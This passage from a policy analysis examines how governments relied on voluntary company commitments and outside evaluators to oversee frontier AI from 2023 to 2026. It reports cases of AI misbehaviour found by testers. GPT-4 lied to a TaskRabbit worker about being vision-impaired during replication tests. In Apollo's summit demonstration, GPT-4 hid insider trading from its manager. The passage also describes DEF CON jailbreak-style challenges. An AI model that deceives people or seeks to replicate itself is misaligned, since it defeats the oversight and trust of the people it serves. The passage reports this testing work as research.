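| What officials check | Documents at first, with model tests planned for later | Filings and, by 2024, answers to political questions | Nothing under the code |
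| Consequence of a breach | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Regulators can withhold acceptance of a filing | None of its own |
| Duties on developers apply from | August 2025 | 2023 | Never |

The capacity explanation correctly predicts only Canada's choice of a voluntary code. China and the EU were also short of evaluators, but they made companies' tests compulsory. The shortage clearly affected who did the testing. In all three cases companies did most or all of it, as they did under the White House commitments. Chinese officials ran their own tests on the one subject where they could already recognise a bad answer.

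The legal means available in 2023 are a better guide to what each government chose than its technical capacity. China's regulators could extend an existing registry, and the EU could amend a bill already well advanced in its legislative process. Canada also had a bill, but it was unfinished and the government wanted something sooner. The Biden administration had no comparable bill close to passing.

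The EU also relied on voluntary commitments while its law was pending. In December 2023 the Commission announced an AI Pact, under which companies would volunteer to meet the law's main duties before the legal deadlines. The White House and Canada had also described their commitments as temporary. This fits the explanation that governments chose voluntary commitments for speed. As a result, only China had binding rules in force for general-purpose models in 2023. The main difference between the EU and Canada is that the EU's law passed and Canada's did not.

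Three cases can show that governments can legislate without evaluators, but not how much a lack of evaluators discourages them. The cases also weren't independent. The EU and Canada both took part in the G7 process that produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and Canada's code resembles the White House text of two months earlier, including the watermarks for images and sound. Canadian officials may have chosen a voluntary code partly because the United States had just done so.

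The EU's choice is also hard to compare with the American one. The EU often regulates products by setting general requirements and leaving companies to show that they meet them, so a duty to self-test was familiar there. The AI Act was already a bill when ChatGPT appeared, and adding an article to an existing bill takes much less political effort than starting a new one. If the EU had started from nothing in 2023, it might have asked companies for promises too. Still, Parliament wrote the duties on foundation models after ChatGPT appeared, knowing that the EU had not yet built the ability to measure such models.

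China is the weakest comparison because its government has so much control over Chinese companies. A Chinese developer could hardly refuse to let a regulator examine its model, even without a legal requirement, so the difference between a promise and a rule matters less there. The Chinese government also mainly wanted to control what chatbots told the public, which its officials were well equipped to judge. China's example shows that a state can require companies to test themselves, but it is weaker evidence of what a government with less power would do about dangers it can't measure.

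The European result was also close. If France, Germany and Italy had prevailed in December, the EU would have had a code of conduct with no initial penalties. Two of the three cases would then have seemed to support the capacity explanation, even though the EU would have had the same number of evaluators.

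## Where governments borrowed technical expertise

Governments that could not test frontier models themselves could use the work of outside experts. In 2023 most people able to do this testing worked at AI companies, small non-profits or security consultancies. How much a government learned from their work depended on who had asked for it and who controlled access to the model.

### The Alignment Research Center and GPT-4

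In the best-documented early case, OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for faults in GPT-4, with no known request from a government. Recruitment began in August 2022, seven months before the model's release. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the experts' fields included cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. One group involved was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR.

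ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to another server and earn money to pay for the server, assuming that nobody tried to stop it. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes described how her team gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server with a copy of itself, and watched where it failed. If a different tool might have helped, they supplied it and tried again. They had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as the web browser and followed the model's commands. In one test, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot.

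ARC could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, so its staff sometimes picked the best of several answers or corrected particular kinds of mistake to estimate what the model might do with more training. They found that the versions they tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI's report said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to train the model further and to test the final version.

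| Step | Who controlled it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of testers | OpenAI | A bias, which OpenAI admitted, towards risks that already concerned academics and AI companies |
| Choice of question and tasks | ARC | A test of replication that OpenAI had not designed |
| Version of the model | OpenAI | No finding about the model that the public received |
| Further training | OpenAI | Corrections by hand in place of a direct measurement |
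| Decision to release | OpenAI | No power for ARC to delay it |
| First publication | OpenAI | A summary in the developer's own report |

There is no public evidence that any official saw ARC's result before OpenAI published it. An official who read the report in March 2023 would have learned that one group had failed to make early versions of GPT-4 replicate themselves, but not whether a tester with deeper access could have succeeded. Officials also had no right to order another test.

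Developers have since used more outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5, the company's 2025 model, for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks, though the company coordinated the work. Barnes had wanted tests before a developer built a much larger model as well as before it released one, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

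### The public test at DEF CON

The White House had more influence over a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. It announced the event in May, on the day Biden and Harris met the AI companies. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. The White House science office helped design the challenges, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), and the organisers based them on two government documents about AI risks and rights.

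The companies decided what to submit. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI built the models, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers did not publish a comparison between the companies, and one would have been unfair because some supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

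Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. One challenge listed in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* was to persuade a model acting as a company's systems administrator to give the user administrator rights. Another was to make a model claim to be a licensed therapist or legal adviser.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of the results. The most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or a role-play. Models also tended to agree with users who sounded like authorities on a subject, even when those users were wrong. Models usually matched the harmfulness of what the user had written and did not push users towards more extreme views. These findings were useful for judging misinformation and bias in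 chatbots, but a conference visitor typing for a few minutes could learn little about whether a model would help an expert build a weapon.

The organisers shared some of the data early with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of legislators interested in AI, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). Mislove wrote at the end of August that the companies would get the data so they could improve their models, and that a full report would follow.

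The full report appeared in April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. By then Biden had signed his executive order and several of the companies had newer models on the market. The published data did not identify which company's model had given which answer, so an official could not have used the report to check whether a particular company had kept its promises. The report described its analysis as independent, though employees of Cohere and Google were among its five authors and the companies, like the other partners, could review it in advance.

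According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), the researchers did not present such events as a substitute for other measures. The next DEF CON event was less flashy. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a simulation of a realistic model evaluation, with more attention to procedure than to clever single prompts.

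### Britain's outside partners

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce commissioned work directly and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, including ARC Evals, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The two founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the taskforce on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. The taskforce wanted a "neutral third party" to develop evaluations so that companies would not be evaluating their own systems.

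The government also hired three more firms, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI, to study how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well existing safeguards worked. The findings were meant to inform discussions with officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*. The government chose the research questions and funded this work, whereas OpenAI had decided which outsiders could test GPT-4.

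One result reached ministers very quickly through a demonstration that Apollo Research, a British non-profit only a few months old, built for the Bletchley summit that November. As Apollo Research (2024) later recounted, the demonstration showed that a language model could strategically deceive its user when under pressure. GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented firm, traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. The taskforce had planned several 10-minute demonstrations for the summit's first day, including this one.

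Such a demonstration needed no special access, because GPT-4 was already on sale. The Frontier AI Taskforce said it was then still working with the companies to secure the early and deeper access they had promised in June. Its partners could show ministers that a model was capable of a certain behaviour, but this was weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use or whether the next model would be more dangerous.

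### RAND and the American consortium

RAND gave the US government policy advice as well as technical research. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order. That year RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House, and until that December he was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

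Critics saw a way for people close to one developer to influence rules for the whole industry. RAND defended its part as ordinary expert advice to policymakers. The reporting duty also applied to Anthropic, so the financial ties do not show that RAND wrote it to benefit the company. The ties could still have affected which dangers seemed most urgent. The order covered biological weapons and self-replication, and Open Philanthropy had long funded work on both.

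That same month, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new US institute. Politico reported that RAND was the expected partner. The legislators wanted an open competition for the money and complained that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other specialists. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process.

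The US institute also set up a consortium, which the Commerce Department launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as universities and civil society groups. Members were to help write guidance on red-teaming, capability tests and watermarks. They joined through cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but cannot pay it.

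This arrangement let the institute collect expert advice cheaply, and the large membership made it harder for any one company to dominate. But the developers knew more about frontier models than the other members did, and membership did not oblige them to let the institute test a model. The arrangement also favoured organisations that could spare their experts' time.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

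The US institute and Scale AI announced the same kind of agreement in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject of the first benchmark, and Scale published it 20 months later, in October 2026. The benchmark, DualChem, is a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

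Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, said that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but that Scale could "easily" build similar tests on any other subject. Scale therefore has a commercial interest in the government continuing to borrow technical expertise. It also signed the White House commitments, and Meta, whose models such tests might cover, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

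Other evaluators now work inside the developers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six METR staff use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the arrangement partly to the company's September accord with the White House, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. So Anthropic picked the evaluator and set the terms under a pledge that the government had obtained.

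METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows what those terms can mean. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see where the gaps were, but they had to trust METR's reading of evidence that it said had several plausible interpretations.

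OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four groups:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults.
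- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the actual scopes were very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

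The four groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows redactions of confidential information and delays before publication. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are unusually detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

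| Arrangement | Who publishes | What developers control | What the testers can disclose about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC and GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI first | The report and its timing | Barnes later described the methods and their limits |
| DEF CON, 2023–24 | The organisers | Review in advance, with some company employees as authors | General problems with the data, but not which model gave which answer |
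| Scale AI and the US institute, 2026 | Scale AI | No announced right to edit results | Overall results, while the questions stay private |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Redaction of non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from 2026 | Apollo, in two reports | Redaction of confidential information and confirmation of employees' statements | The effect of redactions, and any refusal to confirm a statement |

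Testers have gained substantial formal rights since 2023. ARC's result first appeared in OpenAI's report, whereas METR and Apollo can publish their own conclusions and warn readers about missing evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limitations essential to the agreement. But developers still control much of the evidence, and a government that reads only the public reports sees only redacted versions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its audience as the company and the public, with no separate channel to regulators.

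### How independent the experts were

Many of the experts had worked for the companies whose models they tested. Barnes came to ARC after working at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the British taskforce, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. Paul Christiano, whom the US institute later hired, had run a team at OpenAI before he co-founded ARC. He joined the taskforce's advisory board while ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's partners. Rumman Chowdhury led the DEF CON event and co-wrote its report, and she joined the British taskforce that October.

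Funding and personal ties overlapped too. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, one of whose two chief executives was married to Anthropic's president, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC. In 2026 METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR staff with such ties. Gyges considered METR too small for the task and pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time.

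Even an honest evaluator may hold back some criticism if it needs a developer's permission to test the next model. A shared outlook is harder to detect, because people who trained in the same few laboratories may overlook the same dangers without any pressure from an employer. METR's ties have not, however, stopped it from publicly criticising Anthropic's risk report.

The usual reply is that nobody else could have done the work, and the British taskforce's trouble with hiring supports this. In early 2023 very few people outside the companies had tried to make a frontier model act on its own, and excluding everyone who had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind would have removed much of the available experience. This is a good defence of using ARC, but a weaker one for tests on chemistry, biology or hacking, where governments already had their own specialists.

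A shortage of experts does not excuse a lack of safeguards. The British taskforce applied its department's rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs to its appointments, and OpenAI's 2026 scheme includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Money is also less of a constraint than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see several companies' systems could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another, which gives each developer a reason to restrict what evaluators see.

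The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes borrowing expertise from federally funded research centres. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for their government sponsors. The proposal addresses Trump's June order, under which the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would name some of the centres as outside assessors, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not rely on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

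The main weakness of this plan is that the centres would depend on the government. The Defense Department sponsors them and includes the National Security Agency, so they would be checking their own client's work. RAND also runs centres of this kind, but its grants from Open Philanthropy still caused a dispute, because other parts of the organisation can take private money. The assessments would cover classified tests, so officials might see more than METR can publish about Anthropic, while the public might see less. The centres would still need developers to hand over their models, which the June order leaves voluntary.

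## The Seoul commitments and the move to company-written safety rules

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu of China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

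Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and Minimax from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update with new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for the companies' main commitment.

That duty was to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. The idea came from outside government. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept in 2023 and the first company, Anthropic, adopted it that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit. At Seoul, governments asked the rest of the industry to adopt a kind of document that three leading developers had already written.

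### How the promise works

The table follows the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it is headquartered.

| Step | What the company promised | What the company decides | Role of its home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | To assess frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which risks to test for, and how hard to look | The company considers the government's test results "as appropriate" |
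| Set thresholds | To state when a severe risk would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | Where the line lies | Input "as appropriate" |
| Name safeguards | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards to use, and how well they must work | None |
| Continue or stop | To go on only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and otherwise not to develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold | None |
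| Account for it | To publish how it carries out these steps | What is too sensitive to publish | The company shares further detail "as appropriate" |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". For example, under one Anthropic threshold quoted by METR, the company must have stronger safeguards in place if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve in a year with the model to what they could achieve in a year with the online resources of 2023. The company still has to decide what counts as "significantly" and whether the safeguards are good enough.

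Companies also chose how much harm counts as severe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Google DeepMind's gives no figure. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

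Under the definition of a home government, Britain was not the home government of any of the 16 original signatories, although it had co-hosted the summit and had one of the first testing institutes. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, as were eight other signatories. The UK government announced that developers would take input on thresholds from governments and AI safety institutes. The commitments themselves mention "trusted actors", which could include the British institute, but they do not oblige any company to consult it.

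### More precise than July 2023, but no easier to verify

One paragraph of the Seoul text restates the eight White House pledges in shortened form as "current best practices". Through it, seven companies accepted the pledges for the first time, including a Chinese developer that the White House could hardly have recruited. The rest of the text is new and, in several respects, more precise than the pledges.

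Unlike the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. They also cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so a company that draws level with the leader is included, whereas the White House text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Most importantly, the companies at Seoul promised to abandon a model if they could not reduce its risk below their own threshold, for example if it gave real help with a biological weapon. The July 2023 pledges had not required this.

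A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text does not specify who should do the assessing, and no government has to approve a framework or even receive a copy. Companies must explain how outsiders are involved in checking their conduct "if at all", so a company can comply by stating that nobody is. They may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk. An outsider could easily check whether a framework existed by the deadline, but it was as hard as before to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold.

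Supporters considered the text insufficient on its own. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, saw the text as a foundation for domestic regulation.

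### Who published a framework

By September 2024 only four companies had safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Magic had joined the three early adopters in July. Eight more companies had followed by March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, though xAI's framework was still a draft.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit or in the same month | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
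| Published by March 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last two rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework for the most powerful models, so it may have an unpublished one.

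The record was worse when judged by what the frameworks contained. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the commitment. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Companies that published late or not at all faced no penalty, because the commitments contain none.

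### What the frameworks contained

METR's March 2025 comparison checked the 12 published frameworks for nine elements, several of which correspond directly to the Seoul text. Nine frameworks had thresholds based on a model's abilities. Eight had conditions for halting a release, and seven for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down the central promise in full. METR recorded only whether an element was present, which is an easy test to meet. It also had an interest in the success of an idea it had introduced.

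SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, published a stricter study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, and two others reviewed them all. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

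Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any rival had written on each point would have scored 54%, so companies could have fixed much of the weakness if they had been willing. But on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds, copying the best provisions would have scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and none promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The companies did best on describing how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%.

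These percentages compare the frameworks with a demanding ideal, which Stelling and colleagues chose deliberately. They cover only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study's most useful finding is that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

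The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies in 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the graders share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which failed, had not published the framework it promised. It objected that the grading penalises developers who publish their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them, but that does not explain the missing framework.

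### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons, and they have often done so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and mid-2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

Many revisions added detail. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version covers manipulation, misaligned models and risky use of models inside the company. Meta's version from the same month adds loss of control. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and has outsiders review them. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so the Seoul commitments probably explain only part of the added detail.

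The promise to stop weakened over the same period. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Its April 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer's system has already raised the general level of risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause commitments.

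xAI's case is more specific. Its draft framework contained ability thresholds that the final version, published in August 2025, left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, a model xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The final text kept numerical limits for some other risks.

The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so these changes are hard to reconcile with it. A developer could reply that it sets its own thresholds, and that its model does not add a risk that a rival's model has already created. That argument has some force for a single company, but if every company uses it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in different countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify,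 which one company cannot arrange through a voluntary promise.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the 12 frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, the developer's own changelog or announcement did not disclose both the change and its direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Companies did not fully disclose 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

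Zhu's method calls for caution. It counts a change that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as a weakening, which raises the share. A language model did the first coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand, although repeated runs of the model mostly agreed. The result also doesn't apply equally to every company. Since 2025 Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision of its main policy that shows every change. xAI published no account of its four revisions, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about changes and the reasons for them.

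### Unable or unwilling to set thresholds

By May 2024 Britain and the United States both had testing institutes, but the Seoul text still left companies to set the thresholds, possibly because the institutes were too new to do so. The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This suggests that they did not yet have thresholds to give the companies. The institutes also had few models to learn from. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to.

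The companies' difficulties also support this reading. They had the models, staff and computing power, but Stelling and colleagues found that they still did poorly at defining tolerable risk. If OpenAI could not tie its thresholds to particular test scores, a six-month-old government institute was unlikely to do so.

Setting a threshold involves two tasks, and only the first requires technical capacity. The first is to work out which test result means that a model could help to kill a large number of people, which no one could do in 2024. The second is to decide how many deaths, at what probability, society will accept. Governments make that kind of decision about dams, aircraft and nuclear power stations, and companies have no special claim to make it. California later wrote a figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries into its law. The governments at Seoul could have proposed such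 a figure, or asked for the right to approve each company's thresholds.

Governments could also have announced that the promises would become law. The British government had already set out which safety processes a framework should contain, as Zhu notes, so it knew enough to draft a basic requirement. When Computer Weekly asked the British science department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". It did not cite a lack of expertise, though a press office's answer is weak evidence of a government's reasons.

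Later events also suggest that governments were partly unwilling to set thresholds themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at the Paris summit stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, which put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an expert survey on thresholds from around that time, and its examples of existing thresholds all come from companies. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, yet in mid-2026 developers were still writing the thresholds in their own frameworks. If inexperience had been the only obstacle, governments would probably have taken over at least some of that work as their testers improved.

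A government sets the threshold for dangerous abilities in one field, cyber. Trump's June 2026 order gave that task to the National Security Agency, which already had cyber specialists.

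## Whether anyone could check that the promises were kept

To check a promise, an outsider has to know what would count as keeping it and then find out what the company did. The White House commitments of July 2023 made both hard. They included a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, for instance, but did not specify how to measure robustness. Outsiders also cannot see much of the promised work, because companies test models on internal systems, control access to the weights internally, and warn each other of dangers in private. Wang and colleagues interpret only the sixth commitment, on public reports, as requiring companies to publish evidence of what they had done.

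### How the 16 companies scored

The White House set up no monitoring, and the fullest check came from four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. Wang and colleagues scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what it had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point for each yes that its own publications supported. Each score needed a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreement between the two scorers.

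Anthropic's result on the security of model weights shows how the method worked. The evidence comes from the longer version of the paper.

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage and handling of weights | A description of security measures, including controls that need two people, with the stated aim of protecting weights | 1 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | A policy indicating that such a programme exists | 1 |
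| Access only for staff who need it | A policy on managing access that does not specifically mention restricting access to weights | 0 |

Anthropic scored two points out of three (67%) on this commitment, tying with OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score. It lost the third point over the wording of a policy, and may well have restricted access to its weights all along. The two points it earned also don't show that its measures worked. The commitment asked companies to protect their weights to the same standard as their most valuable trade secrets, and nobody can judge from a blog post whether a company did that.

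Across all eight commitments, OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Different versions of the paper report averages between 52% and 54%, and the scores in its full grid add up to 251 of 480 points, or 52%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points | What a missing point could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
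| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 | No test, or a test that the company described too briefly |
| Information sharing | 50% | 0 | No sharing, or confidential sharing |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 | Poor security, or secrecy about good security |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 8 | Probably no suitable scheme |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 1 | No working mark or detection tool |
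| Public reports | 64% | 0 | No public report on that subject |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 | Very little, because the text sets no standard |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 | Very little, for the same reason |

### What the scores cannot show

A company may have missed a point because it broke its promise or only because it disclosed too little. Adobe, for example, wrote that it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point because it did not make clear which risks the tests covered.

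Silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise for two of the commitments. A bounty for reporting flaws is useless unless outsiders know about it, so a company with no visible scheme probably has none. The other commitment was to publish reports, so failing to publish comes close to breaking it. Companies missed 40 of the 112 available points for public reports, and only Anthropic earned all seven of its own. A missed point is still not always a breach, because the study scored each company's flagship model, while the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best.

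The scores can also be too generous. Eight companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce them. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall average falls to 49%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta got its point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Because the researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, a leak or a news investigation could not lower a score.

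OpenAI's score of 83% measures how well its publications showed that it kept its promises. The share it actually kept could be higher or lower. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway.

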